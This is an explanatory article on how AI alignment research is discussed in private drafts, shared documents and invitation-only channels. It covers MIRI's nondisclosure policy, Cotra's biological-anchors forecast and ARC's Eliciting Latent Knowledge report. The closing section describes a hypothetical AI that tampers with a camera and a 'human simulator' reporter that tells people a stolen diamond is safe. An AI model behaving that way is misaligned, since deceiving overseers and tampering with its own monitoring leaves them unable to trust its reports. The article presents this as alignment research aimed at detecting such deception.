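# Private drafts, shared documents and invitation-only channels in AI alignment research

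## What is private discussion in alignment research, and where does it take place?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on the risks if they do not. Its results appear in papers and on public websites, but much of the debate behind them happens in private discussion, meaning exchanges among invited people that the public cannot read. These take place in Google Docs that colleagues share and the comments on them, in invitation-only Slack and Discord workspaces, and in drafts that nobody ever posts. Outsiders know about private discussion mostly from participants' own accounts and from individual cases that came to light, so its extent is hard to measure.

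### The field and its public venues

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment research, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical list includes the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), the AI companies Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30), nonprofits, university groups, and independent researchers listed individually. These rough figures are based on team pages, LinkedIn, published work and what the post calls an intuitive guess. One commenter put DeepMind's safety team alone at over 40, and another suspected that the true total was 50% higher, or even double.

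Paul Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that most of these people work on one of three things: studying how training produces misaligned behavior, building monitoring and controls to limit the damage a misbehaving system can do, or looking for ways to detect misalignment. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), one of a few organizations that appear often in the history of private discussion. ARC is a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work. It aims to analyze a neural network's workings to explain why the network produces the outputs it does, whereas the usual method is to run the network many times and count the results.

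The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI would be a problem, and the institute turned to alignment. By its own account, MIRI worked on mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018, grew pessimistic around 2020, and now works on public communication and technical governance. It wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment.

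Much of the money has come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. The funder began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015 and has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes. It has also employed its own researchers, so it can write drafts as well as fund them.

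These people share and discuss their work publicly in a handful of places. They post papers to arXiv, a preprint server that has long been the main channel for circulating computer science papers before peer review, according to CERN Courier (2026). LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. The Alignment Forum, which officially launched in October 2018 according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, runs on the same database as LessWrong. It is semi-private, meaning that anyone can read it but only approved members can post without review. AI companies and nonprofits also publish on their own blogs, without an outside editor.

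Online posts matter more in alignment research than in most sciences. A reply under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a count in which alignment posts and preprints together rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, with posts growing much faster than preprints. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, expresses the hope that the forum will become the field's archive and library. The forum can only become this if people post their discussions there.

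### The private spaces

Most of this discussion takes place in shared documents, usually Google Docs. A file's owner can give people one of three roles. Viewers can read the text, commenters can also attach remarks, and editors can also change the text and, by default, add people and change permissions. Viewers and commenters can download a copy unless the owner switches that off. A separate setting controls whether the file is open only to people on a list, to anyone who has the link, or to the whole public through search. Google caps the list at 600 individual addresses per file, about the size of the entire technical field in the 2025 count.

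Much of the discussion takes place in comment threads in the margin of a shared document. A reader highlights a sentence and objects to it, the author answers, and a third person disagrees with both of them. Eventually someone marks the thread as resolved, which hides it. The threads are attached to the file, so they aren't copied when the author pastes the text into a forum's editor.

Invitation-only channels on Slack or Discord are quicker and messier. In a comment on the 2022 LessWrong post *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a newcomer described keeping a running research log in a Slack channel that a mentor could check when convenient. The newcomer did not know whom to add, because some of the ideas might be harmful in the wrong hands. Joining a chat can also give someone access to documents. In Google Chat, sharing a file with a space gives access to everyone who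 joins that space later.

Authors can also share unpublished drafts on a forum, without using Google. LessWrong lets them invite others, by name or by link, to read, comment on or edit a post before it is published, though according to its guide, readers can pass the link on. In the site's earlier editor, also according to the guide, turning off link access could make a draft's comments disappear. Before that, LessWrong had tried letting users leave ordinary comments on drafts. One problem, according to a reply under *What do drafts look like*, was that nobody was sure whether those comments should remain on the published version.

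Internal safety documents are the memos, messages, policies and assessments about safety that people inside an AI company write for their own staff or board. They differ from the forms of private discussion above because readers get access by working at the company. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes a hypothetical employee whose department stumbles on something useful for alignment. The company doesn't want to pursue the finding, because it does nothing for the product, or release it, because it might reveal what the product will be. The employee asks around for a while and gives up. In this example, ordinary commercial caution is enough to keep the finding private.

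Nobody seems to have connected these spaces. The same author proposed a central hub where researchers from any organization could deposit sensitive work, with tight control over who could read what, and then asked about a dozen people in the field whether they would want it. They thought it might be useful if many people adopted it, but none of them was keen to run it. The author concluded that the proposal did not fill the gap, which left informal networks and their links.

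### One document, from note to paper

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit comes to think that a popular method of monitoring AI systems has a flaw, and writes four pages explaining why.

The author first shares the four pages with two colleagues, in a restricted file that only the three of them can read. Nobody can usefully cite it, because other readers couldn't open it to check the citation. The record consists of the file and its past versions, all of which the author can delete.

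The colleagues think the idea has promise, so the author expands the note to fifteen pages and sends it to twenty people, who can comment on it. This is draft circulation, and their criticism is informal peer review, because the author picked the reviewers and no editor will base a decision on their comments. In a field of 600, twenty readers are one person in thirty, and if the author chose well, they may include most of those who work on this exact problem. They can now use the argument in their own thinking and perhaps mention it in print as an unpublished draft if the author agrees, but their own readers still can't look it up. The record now includes objections and replies in the margin, which only the author and these twenty people can see.

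The link then spreads beyond the original readers. One of the twenty asks whether a new hire could see the draft, and the author, tired of approving requests one at a time, switches the file to "anyone with the link". Somebody pastes the link into a Slack channel. The author now has no list of who has read the draft, because Google shows visitors who are not signed in as anonymous animals. The document is private only in the sense that strangers don't know where to find it. A blogger could cite it by posting the link, but the text may change next week, and the author can disable the link at any time. After that, only downloaded copies remain, and they may differ from one another.

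If the author posts the draft on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, anyone can read it and cite it by its address, with a date and a name attached. Public comments appear below the post, but earlier private comments on the draft leave almost no trace except, sometimes, a line of thanks. For example, ARC thanks Geoffrey Irving and Jess Riedel for their comments on one of its posts, but readers can't tell from the post what they objected to or whether ARC gave way.

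The last stage is a citable paper in a standard format on an archival server. This step has become harder. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). An argument that a monitoring method is flawed, with no experiment attached, could easily count as a position paper. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). The change was meant to curb fraudulent submissions. Independent researchers never had an institutional address, so it may matter less to them than the position-paper rule. Researchers now have more reason to leave an essay-like report as a forum post.

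Many documents stop earlier than that or skip a stage. A company's researchers may go straight from an internal memo to a paper. A draft may be well known to its twenty readers for years without anyone else seeing it.

### Research debt

When a document stops early, someone else has to work out the rest. In *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) use the title phrase for the work newcomers must do because a field has not explained and digested its ideas well in public. The remedy is distillation, or reworking an idea until it is easier to grasp, which they think can take as much skill as finding the idea.

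They argue that if N people in a field are trying to understand one another, each has to explain their own ideas and absorb those of N − 1 others. The effort for each person is therefore roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b is the effort of understanding one other person's explanation. Putting more effort into explaining lowers b, and the saving is multiplied by the number of readers. If ten extra hours of writing would save each reader one hour, the extra work isn't worthwhile for two readers, but it saves twenty hours in total for twenty readers and six hundred hours for six hundred.

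Two colleagues who share an office can fill in the gaps by asking, so the four-page note's author was right to leave it rough. Research debt builds up when a text stays rough and the people who need it can no longer ask. *Research Debt* observes in a side note that some people often have a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared publicly, frequently because traditional venues would not publish it. Private discussion can clear the debt for participants but not for everyone else. The essay also shows how little outsiders see of such discussion, since it thanks 26 people for their comments, Geoffrey Irving again among them, but prints none of the comments.

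### Private for now and private for good

Authors intend to publish most drafts and keep them private only while improving them. Other texts stay private permanently, or at least nobody plans to release them.

MIRI moved most of its work toward the second kind in 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release promised a specific safety benefit. Ordinary drafts, by contrast, are published unless something prevents it.

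One reason for the policy was fear of information hazards, which are true pieces of information whose spread could cause harm. Soares explained this fear by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic carries upper and lower bounds through a calculation to show how large the error can be. It makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up, and if all alignment insights were like that, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but people relied on it to invent methods that can. An alignment insight might similarly help someone build more dangerous systems, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which type an insight was. MIRI also had practical reasons for the policy. Its early results were not much use to outsiders and took time to explain, and its researchers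 reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. That report is limited evidence because it comes from the people who chose the policy.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI expected this to make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors that its work deserved their money. Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from its ideas and might waste time rediscovering them. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the step was useful, if only because the community would learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future.

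Temporarily and permanently private work are less distinct than the policy suggests. MIRI kept the option of releasing any result later, or of showing it to a few trusted groups first, so work withheld indefinitely could still be published. A draft meant for publication can also stay private without anyone deciding that it should. For example, its author may plan to post it after one more round of comments, then take a new job and never return to it. Its readers may assume for years that it will appear.

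## Why do researchers discuss drafts in private rather than in public?

In January 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked LessWrong's readers why anyone would prefer commenting on private drafts to commenting in public. When colleagues invited Wei Dai to comment on AI safety drafts in Google Docs, the drafts quickly filled with discussion, often with ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some of the commenters almost never posted in public. Some comments only pointed out typos, but many were substantive, and a lot of those left no trace in the final text because the author disagreed or had no room for them. Wei Dai preferred to comment in public, where the effort would not be wasted.

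The tenfold figure is one well-connected reader's impression, not a count. The answers Wei Dai received are among the few direct statements of motive, but they are biased because the people who avoided public forums, whose silence most needed explaining, were the least likely to explain themselves on LessWrong.

### The answers Wei Dai received

A user called ESRogs put privacy first, because people don't want their offhand thoughts on the record, especially if they represent an organization. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, agreed, but thought that for many documents a general feeling of safety mattered more than literal secrecy. If someone makes a loose remark in public, critics may attack a part that was never the point. The author can then spend an hour defending a side issue, or stay silent and seem to be dodging. The criticism may look fair to onlookers even if the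 author has had the same argument ten times before.

People may also admit things in private that they would not say in public. In another discussion, Wei Dai mentioned a safety researcher who had privately admitted having little idea how their work would contribute to safe AI. As far as Wei Dai knew, the researcher had not published these doubts. Despite preferring public comments, Wei Dai thought a private forum might help researchers air such doubts.

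ESRogs also liked attaching comments to specific lines, so that readers see them in context. Raemon added that this helps people keep track of a long discussion, and that authors can revise a shared document as they go, whereas a second draft of a published post feels strange. A public document with the same software features would have these advantages too, so they don't explain why people want the document to be private.

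Another reader pointed out that an invitation makes people feel specifically asked for their opinion. A user called Elo attributed the difference to tone, saying that author and commenter in a Google Doc both see a comment as an attempt to help, while LessWrong comments often open by telling the author what is wrong. Habryka, also from the LessWrong team, thought this was partly fixable and partly unavoidable in public discussion. In his view, a conversation can usually be only as cooperative as the least trusting pair of participants allows. Five people form 10 pairs and fifty people form 1,225, so a large audience almost certainly includes two people who distrust each other.

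Elo also said that people are free to be wrong in a draft, since a mistake there has no long-term consequences. A user called Dr. Jamchie guessed that karma played a part. LessWrong readers vote comments up or down, so a commenter can lose karma there but not in Google Docs.

Lukas Gloor, the only one to give a number, said that polishing a comment for the public took him three to five times as long as writing it roughly, and that this often removed his motivation to comment at all. Much of the extra work went into qualifications. Among people who knew him, he could write that an AI might carry out some complicated sequence of actions without anyone concluding that he had confident views about the future, but in public he felt a strong urge to hedge the same sentence.

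Wei Dai found private documents more stressful than public threads, partly because he feared he wouldn't be invited again if he made a poor comment.

### Chosen critics or strangers

The fullest defence of private drafts came from a user called Thrasymachus, who used and preferred them. He gave three benefits for authors. An author usually knows who can improve a piece, so sharing it widely would lower the average quality of the feedback. An author who sends someone a draft also implicitly promises to take their criticism seriously, but makes no such promise to everyone who comments on a public post. Invited critics therefore have more reason to make an effort, and the exchange can strengthen a working relationship. Finally, an author would rather have a friend catch an embarrassing mistake, or a sentence that people could read as objectionable, than have it sit in an internet archive. Thrasymachus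 noted that people had already used community members' offhand remarks to accuse them of serious faults.

Thrasymachus thought discussing drafts privately was also good for the field. A small network can refine early work while little is at stake. When authors publish, they risk their reputations on the claim that the result deserves other people's time. If the refining happened in public, authors would have to sort through irrelevant objections, and critics' careful remarks might be ignored. He wanted public discussion to be fairly adversarial, because a chosen circle can all miss the same problem and outsiders may notice it. He also conceded that some people who would be useful in such a circle might never get into one.

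Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued instead in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* (2012) that people should hold any discussion that isn't sensitive in public. He had learned a great deal from private messages, but he preferred public discussions mainly because strangers can find them. On Felicifia, a forum he used, more than half of those who answered a question about how they found the site said they had come across it through Google. Public threads are also easy to link to, which saves explaining the same thing again or asking every participant for permission to forward their words. They are easier to search and more likely to survive. They also attract feedback from people the author doesn't know, which Tomasik thought might be the most useful kind, since an author is least likely to have heard a stranger's ideas before.

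Thrasymachus and Tomasik can both be right about strangers' comments, because opening a draft to everyone may lower the average quality of comments and still produce the single best one. An author who feels obliged to answer every comment will care about the average, so Tomasik's argument is stronger for authors who have time to skim fifty comments for the one that matters. He also acknowledged that readers who spend time on a weak piece have less time for a better one.

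Tomasik opens with a remark by Yudkowsky that writing to one person takes as much time and energy as talking to thousands. One LessWrong commenter argued that public writing saves less time than this suggests. An hour-long private explanation takes an hour from both the explainer and the listener. A public essay still takes an hour from each reader, so it can at most halve the total time per person, however many people read it. A conversation tailored to the listener may be about twice as efficient, which would cancel the gain. Others replied that an expert's hour is often worth far more than a reader's, and that everyone following a public discussion sees the corrections. To correct an error after a series of private conversations, the explainer would have to track down each listener, and few people would bother.

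Thrasymachus was not very worried that private comments would be wasted, since anyone who cared could rewrite one and post it. Raemon replied that in practice people don't, and that reminding them doesn't change their incentives. In one exception, a researcher asked colleagues in the Slack workspace of Constellation, a Bay Area center for AI safety researchers, how the technical field had changed since September 2023. The answers appeared on the EA Forum as *how the ai safety technical landscape has changed*. Even in this simple case, each contributor had to give permission and decide about attribution, and the answers needed some editing to protect anonymity.

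### A commenter's arithmetic

Suppose a researcher has spotted a flaw in a colleague's draft, which twenty people can read in a shared document and a hundred would read if it were public. These numbers are invented, but the estimate of the effort needed for polishing comes from Gloor's range.

The researcher needs 10 minutes to write the objection roughly in the margin and 40 minutes to write it for the public. The researcher also estimates a one in fifty chance that someone will misread the public version and cause a dispute that takes 20 hours to resolve, which adds an expected 24 minutes. The public comment therefore takes an expected 64 minutes, compared with 10 for the private one.

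Each person who reads the objection saves the 3 minutes they would have spent finding the flaw. The private comment saves its twenty readers one hour in total, and the public comment saves its hundred readers five hours. Writing the public comment would take the researcher 54 more minutes and save other people 240 more minutes.

A perfectly impartial researcher would comment in public, but one who values other people's time at less than about 22% of their own would comment privately, especially since the draft's author will probably read the comment closely and return the favor. The researcher then has little reason to post the comment publicly afterwards. Polishing it would take another 30 minutes and the risk is still equivalent to 24 more, for the same total of 54, and the researcher already has the colleague's gratitude. This is consistent with Raemon's observation that people don't repost.

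Suppose that a hundred researchers each write one such comment a year, and that each has access to only a fifth of the documents. Each misses about 80 comments. If everybody commented in public, each would spend 54 extra minutes and save about 240 minutes, a net saving of roughly three hours. But any one of them could go back to private comments, save the 54 minutes, and still read what everyone else had posted. If each researcher counts only their own time, they will all comment privately and lose the three hours.

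The result depends heavily on how many people would read the public version. If only 38 of the hundred reached the comment, the extra benefit to others would also be 54 minutes, and making the discussion public would bring no net benefit. Thrasymachus's worry about shouting into the void is in effect a guess that this number is low, while Tomasik's evidence from Felicifia suggests that it can grow for years as strangers arrive through search engines. The calculation also assumes that people write equally good comments in public and in private. If fear of public criticism keeps them from writing at all, moving the discussion into the open could lose some of the comments it was meant to share.

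### Information hazards

A researcher may also keep a draft private because the idea in it is an information hazard that could help someone build more dangerous AI. Polishing the draft, which would remove the embarrassment of a clumsy argument, makes a dangerous idea easier to use. The author also needs readers who will keep quiet, and may have to turn away the best critic because that person works on making AI more capable. When the author only wants comfort, kind and competent readers are enough, and it does little harm if one of them later describes the argument to a friend. Comfort mainly benefits the people sharing the document, who can give it up whenever they like, while the harm from a hazard would fall on outsiders, and nobody can take the idea back once it has spread.

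The two reasons, avoiding hazards and working comfortably, are harder to separate in a researcher's own thinking. When MIRI explained its 2018 nondisclosure policy, it reported that many of its researchers shied away from insights if they had not yet thought through how these might advance AI capabilities. They could rarely be sure that an insight was safe, because its consequences might appear only five or ten years later. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would leave without a lengthy process and everyone's active support. Researchers thought more freely there, and they also noticed how much they had been thinking about how their work would look to other people, which is a matter of comfort rather than hazards.

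MIRI's policy let its researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and assess its risks before wider release. Previously, they had worried about the risks before telling anyone. MIRI considered the change useful even when the fear later turned out to be silly. The researchers' own reports support keeping early ideas private for a short period better than they support keeping them private for years.

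A few people on LessWrong are stricter and would rather researchers stopped casually posting even ordinary alignment results. They accept that this would slow alignment research, but think it would slow progress toward dangerous AI more. On that view, the arithmetic above gives the wrong answer because some of the hundred public readers do harm with what they learn.

### Working for an AI company

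Gloor and Thrasymachus mostly described risks to their own standing. Researchers at AI companies must also consider the interests of their employer, which may decide whether they can publish at all. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on releasing all research, including alignment work. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). They were meant to protect a competitive lead. Researchers under such rules may have to keep a draft private even if they are comfortable with it and see no hazard in it.

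Staff also hold back opinions that no publication rule covers. In a 2025 LessWrong thread, *safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee wrote that people at AI companies tend to be "a bit cagier and less blunt" than is ideal. Inside Anthropic, this employee regularly criticized the AI race with few social consequences, but did not expect the same to be true at other companies. A Google DeepMind researcher argued that if a safety researcher publicly called for a halt to AI development, either nobody would notice, or colleagues would be annoyed and the researcher would lose influence inside the company. The DeepMind researcher thought an internal memo would be less risky and might persuade more of the people who mattered, and advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company on a podcast is not fully speaking their mind.

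An advocate of a global ban on superintelligence objected that policymakers look to these researchers to learn whether the danger is real, and will conclude that things are under control if the researchers keep quiet to preserve their influence. The advocate thought that even 12 respected people speaking up inside one company would change what their colleagues felt able to say. Each employee faces the same problem as the commenter, with higher stakes, because the employee bears the consequences of speaking while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The participants were discussing political statements, but a draft that criticizes an employer's safety plan would put its author in much the same position.

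The 2026 post *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, gives a harsher explanation. It blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for the alignment community's failure to hold AI companies to account. Its main example is Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. The researcher understood that Christiano had argued inside the company against part of its strategy of scaling up language models, but could find no public criticism from those years. The researcher also recalls strongly downvoting an article on the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. These are one insider's recollections in support of a larger accusation, but admitting the downvote went against the researcher's own interest.

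Some company research stayed private because it had no suitable outlet. When OpenAI opened an alignment research blog in December 2025, Naomi Bashkansky, who had joined its alignment team that January, wrote in *Announcing* (2025) that the company had more safety research than she had expected. She added that much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and that most of the company's researchers were not on LessWrong. The new blog's first post, *Hello World*, compares it to a lab notebook and promises work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Google DeepMind's safety researchers already had an outlet, according to one of them, because they mostly posted informal work directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

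The launch immediately drew the kind of unsolicited feedback that Tomasik valued. *Hello World* mentioned OpenAI's research toward AI that can improve itself, and a LessWrong reader objected that a safety team should ask whether anyone could build such a system safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have addressed this, and the team added to it OpenAI's earlier statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems unless they can control them.

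## Which major alignment and forecasting reports were first released as shared Google Docs?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI will transform the world and the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on getting honest answers out of AI systems, two of the field's best-known reports, reached the public as shared Google files. The body of Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds is also in Google Docs, though an earlier forecast of his appeared on his employer's website. Anyone with the link could read these files, but their authors released them much as they would have sent a draft to colleagues, asking for comments and, in the forecasts, warning that the numbers might change.

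### Cotra's folder

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. On September 18, 2020, she posted a short note on LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines*, linking to a Google Drive folder. The report came with a quantitative model written in Python. Readers could also use a tool from the research group Ought to see other people's forecasts for the model's inputs.

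Cotra said she had so far focused on the structure of the argument, and that the estimates were "very much in flux". She had written most of the text before July and had not finished incorporating the feedback she had received since. She asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter. The conclusions did not yet reflect the funder's institutional view, and the report might contain errors.

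Ajeya Cotra wanted criticism of her report without wide publicity. Sharing it as a link to a folder was a reasonable approach, because few people will open a report of more than 200 pages unless they mean to engage with it, whereas anyone can absorb a chart in seconds and pass it on without the caveats. She had no way to enforce her request to limit how it was shared. For a while the report didn't circulate widely, even among sympathetic readers. That December a user named Aaron, who had come across it long after its release, copied her note to the EA Forum with her permission.

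### How the forecast works

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI". In a 2021 interview about the draft with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, she defined the term as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Because that is hard to forecast directly, she instead asked in what year somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

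Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a guide to Cotra's method in 2022. The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Since the human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" the brain. No single way of counting this is right, so she used six, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

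| Anchor | What training the AI would take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
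| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback taking up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the above | More than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

The six anchors together get 90% of the weight. The other 10% covers the possibility that all of them are far too low. For scale, Google trained PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the lifetime anchor requires 4,000 times as much.

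Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors. She started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly one for each synapse. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, which would lower the estimate by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. After comparing cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves, she concluded that machine learning in 2020 was probably around 100 times less efficient than nature. On balance, she assumed a model ten times the size of her best guess for the brain.

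The computation for training is then roughly the product of three numbers: the operations the model performs per second of experience, the number of examples it has to learn from, and the length of each example in seconds. The last number, the "horizon", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This is clear at once when a model predicts the next word of a sentence, but it might take years when a model runs a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, and named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. She told Filan that her full distribution over training computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

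The second step is to estimate how much computation people can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

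If algorithms become twice as efficient every two and a half years, the three trends together increase effective computing power roughly tenfold over the same period. Once spending reaches its ceiling, a tenfold gain takes about four years. The centers of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five factors of ten apart, so getting from one to the other would take between 13 and 21 years. Cotra chose the weights by judgment, and a different choice could easily move the forecast by a decade.

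The last step is to add up the share of the distribution that someone could afford by each year. This gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the later years, because researchers would probably have found other routes.

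### A draft that people cited as if it were finished

The draft quickly became a standard reference. Well over a hundred posts and comments link to Cotra's note on LessWrong, the latest from July 2026. One reviewer there called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, and compared it to a climate model and rival methods to extending a line on a temperature chart. The reviewer expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, but thought everybody should start from her framework and change the inputs.

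Most people learned about the framework secondhand. Epoch's guide cites the draft as "Cotra, 2020", as if it were a published paper, but also notes that it was "still just a draft" about 20 months after its release. Epoch had heard that people working on AI governance were already using the results, and thought the report had probably had a strong influence on many safety researchers. It wrote another summary because it thought few of them had read the whole report or knew its limitations. People therefore often relied on the draft without having seen its warnings.

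Cotra announced her main revision separately, in a two-year update on her personal timelines posted in August 2022. A day later, an EA Forum post titled "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040" reduced the update to two median dates. Two years earlier she had asked people not to share the report's graphics without the report, but a median is even easier to share on its own. A reader who hears only "2050" won't learn that the same model gave a 10% probability for 2031.

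In the best-known attack, from December 2021, Yudkowsky objected that brains and neural networks work by different mechanisms, so the computation that went into one is no guide to what the other will need. In a 2025 discussion, a defender of Cotra's approach conceded that the worry was fair. The approach depends on human designs lagging behind nature by roughly the same amount in different fields, and the defender described the support for that as "very small and fragile", consisting of one eight-page document. To believe it more firmly, the defender would want a precise method for choosing what to compare, more artifacts, and a check that the gap between nature and technology was equally regular in 1950 or 2000. The defender still thought biological anchors were better than every other way of forecasting AI, and that their main flaw was leaving out how much AI would speed up AI research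 before it became transformative.

Yudkowsky had started that discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, by recalling what Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person. They had said that Cotra's forecast and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI represented the funder's thinking, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its grants to rest on roughly those premises. He had since heard people reply that the draft was never an official view and that staff were free to disagree with it. He was not satisfied with that reply and wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI much sooner had been able to direct substantial funds.

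The defender, who had once worked at a center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the organization's view around 2020, but doubted that it had changed many technical grants. Even people who expect AI to take 30 years usually prepare for it to come sooner, because they have more influence in that case. The defender also remembered asking a staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member didn't want grantees to fit their beliefs to the funder's. Another participant described a confidential talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but not say so publicly, because they feared drawing others into AI without convincing them of the risk.

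These are memories of events five or more years old, from people with a stake in the argument. Cotra's 2021 comments to Filan are better evidence, since she made them before anyone was assigning blame. She said Open Philanthropy's biggest question was whether there was a believable case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would spend more on AI risk and could back more specific projects, aimed at existing institutions and kinds of systems. If transformative AI was at least 40 years away, supporting slow, broad efforts, such as work with high school students, would make more sense. Open Philanthropy had already been betting on the shorter range, and the draft supported that bet.

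Yudkowsky objected to the median of the distribution, while the decision Cotra described depended on its early years. Both can be right about the draft's influence, since it may have justified spending on AI risk and also made people who expected AI within a decade look unreasonable to the largest funder in the field.

People are still arguing about Cotra's draft after more than five years. In the essay behind the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s and says it was prescient in many ways. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replied on LessWrong in February 2026. Alexander then reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had raised a point about one of Cotra's estimates that he had never heard. The podcast's link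 to the report goes to the Google Drive folder.

### The problem of the tampered camera

Cotra also coauthored the other major report released as a Google Doc. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posted *ARC's first technical report*, an announcement of a few paragraphs that links to the document. ARC invited readers to ask questions, however basic or confused, on the forums for the rest of the month. LessWrong's topic page on *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists the post as a one-minute read with 90 comments, because the forum hosted the discussion but not the report itself.

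In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates its many locks and machines. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to it.

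Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence could produce footage of a safe diamond by stopping the thief, or by letting the thief take it and tampering with the camera, and the footage would look the same. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must have represented the tampering. This is the "latent knowledge" in the report's title. The task is to train a "reporter", an extra component with access to the predictor's internal calculations, to say honestly whether the diamond is still there.

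The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people know the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal conclusions into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two always agree in simple cases, so the training can't distinguish them. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator even gets the higher score, because it copies the mistake. When someone has tampered with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

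Christiano and colleagues work on this through a two-player game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The world must be consistent but can be unlikely. They chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterward, when there would be little time to find another.

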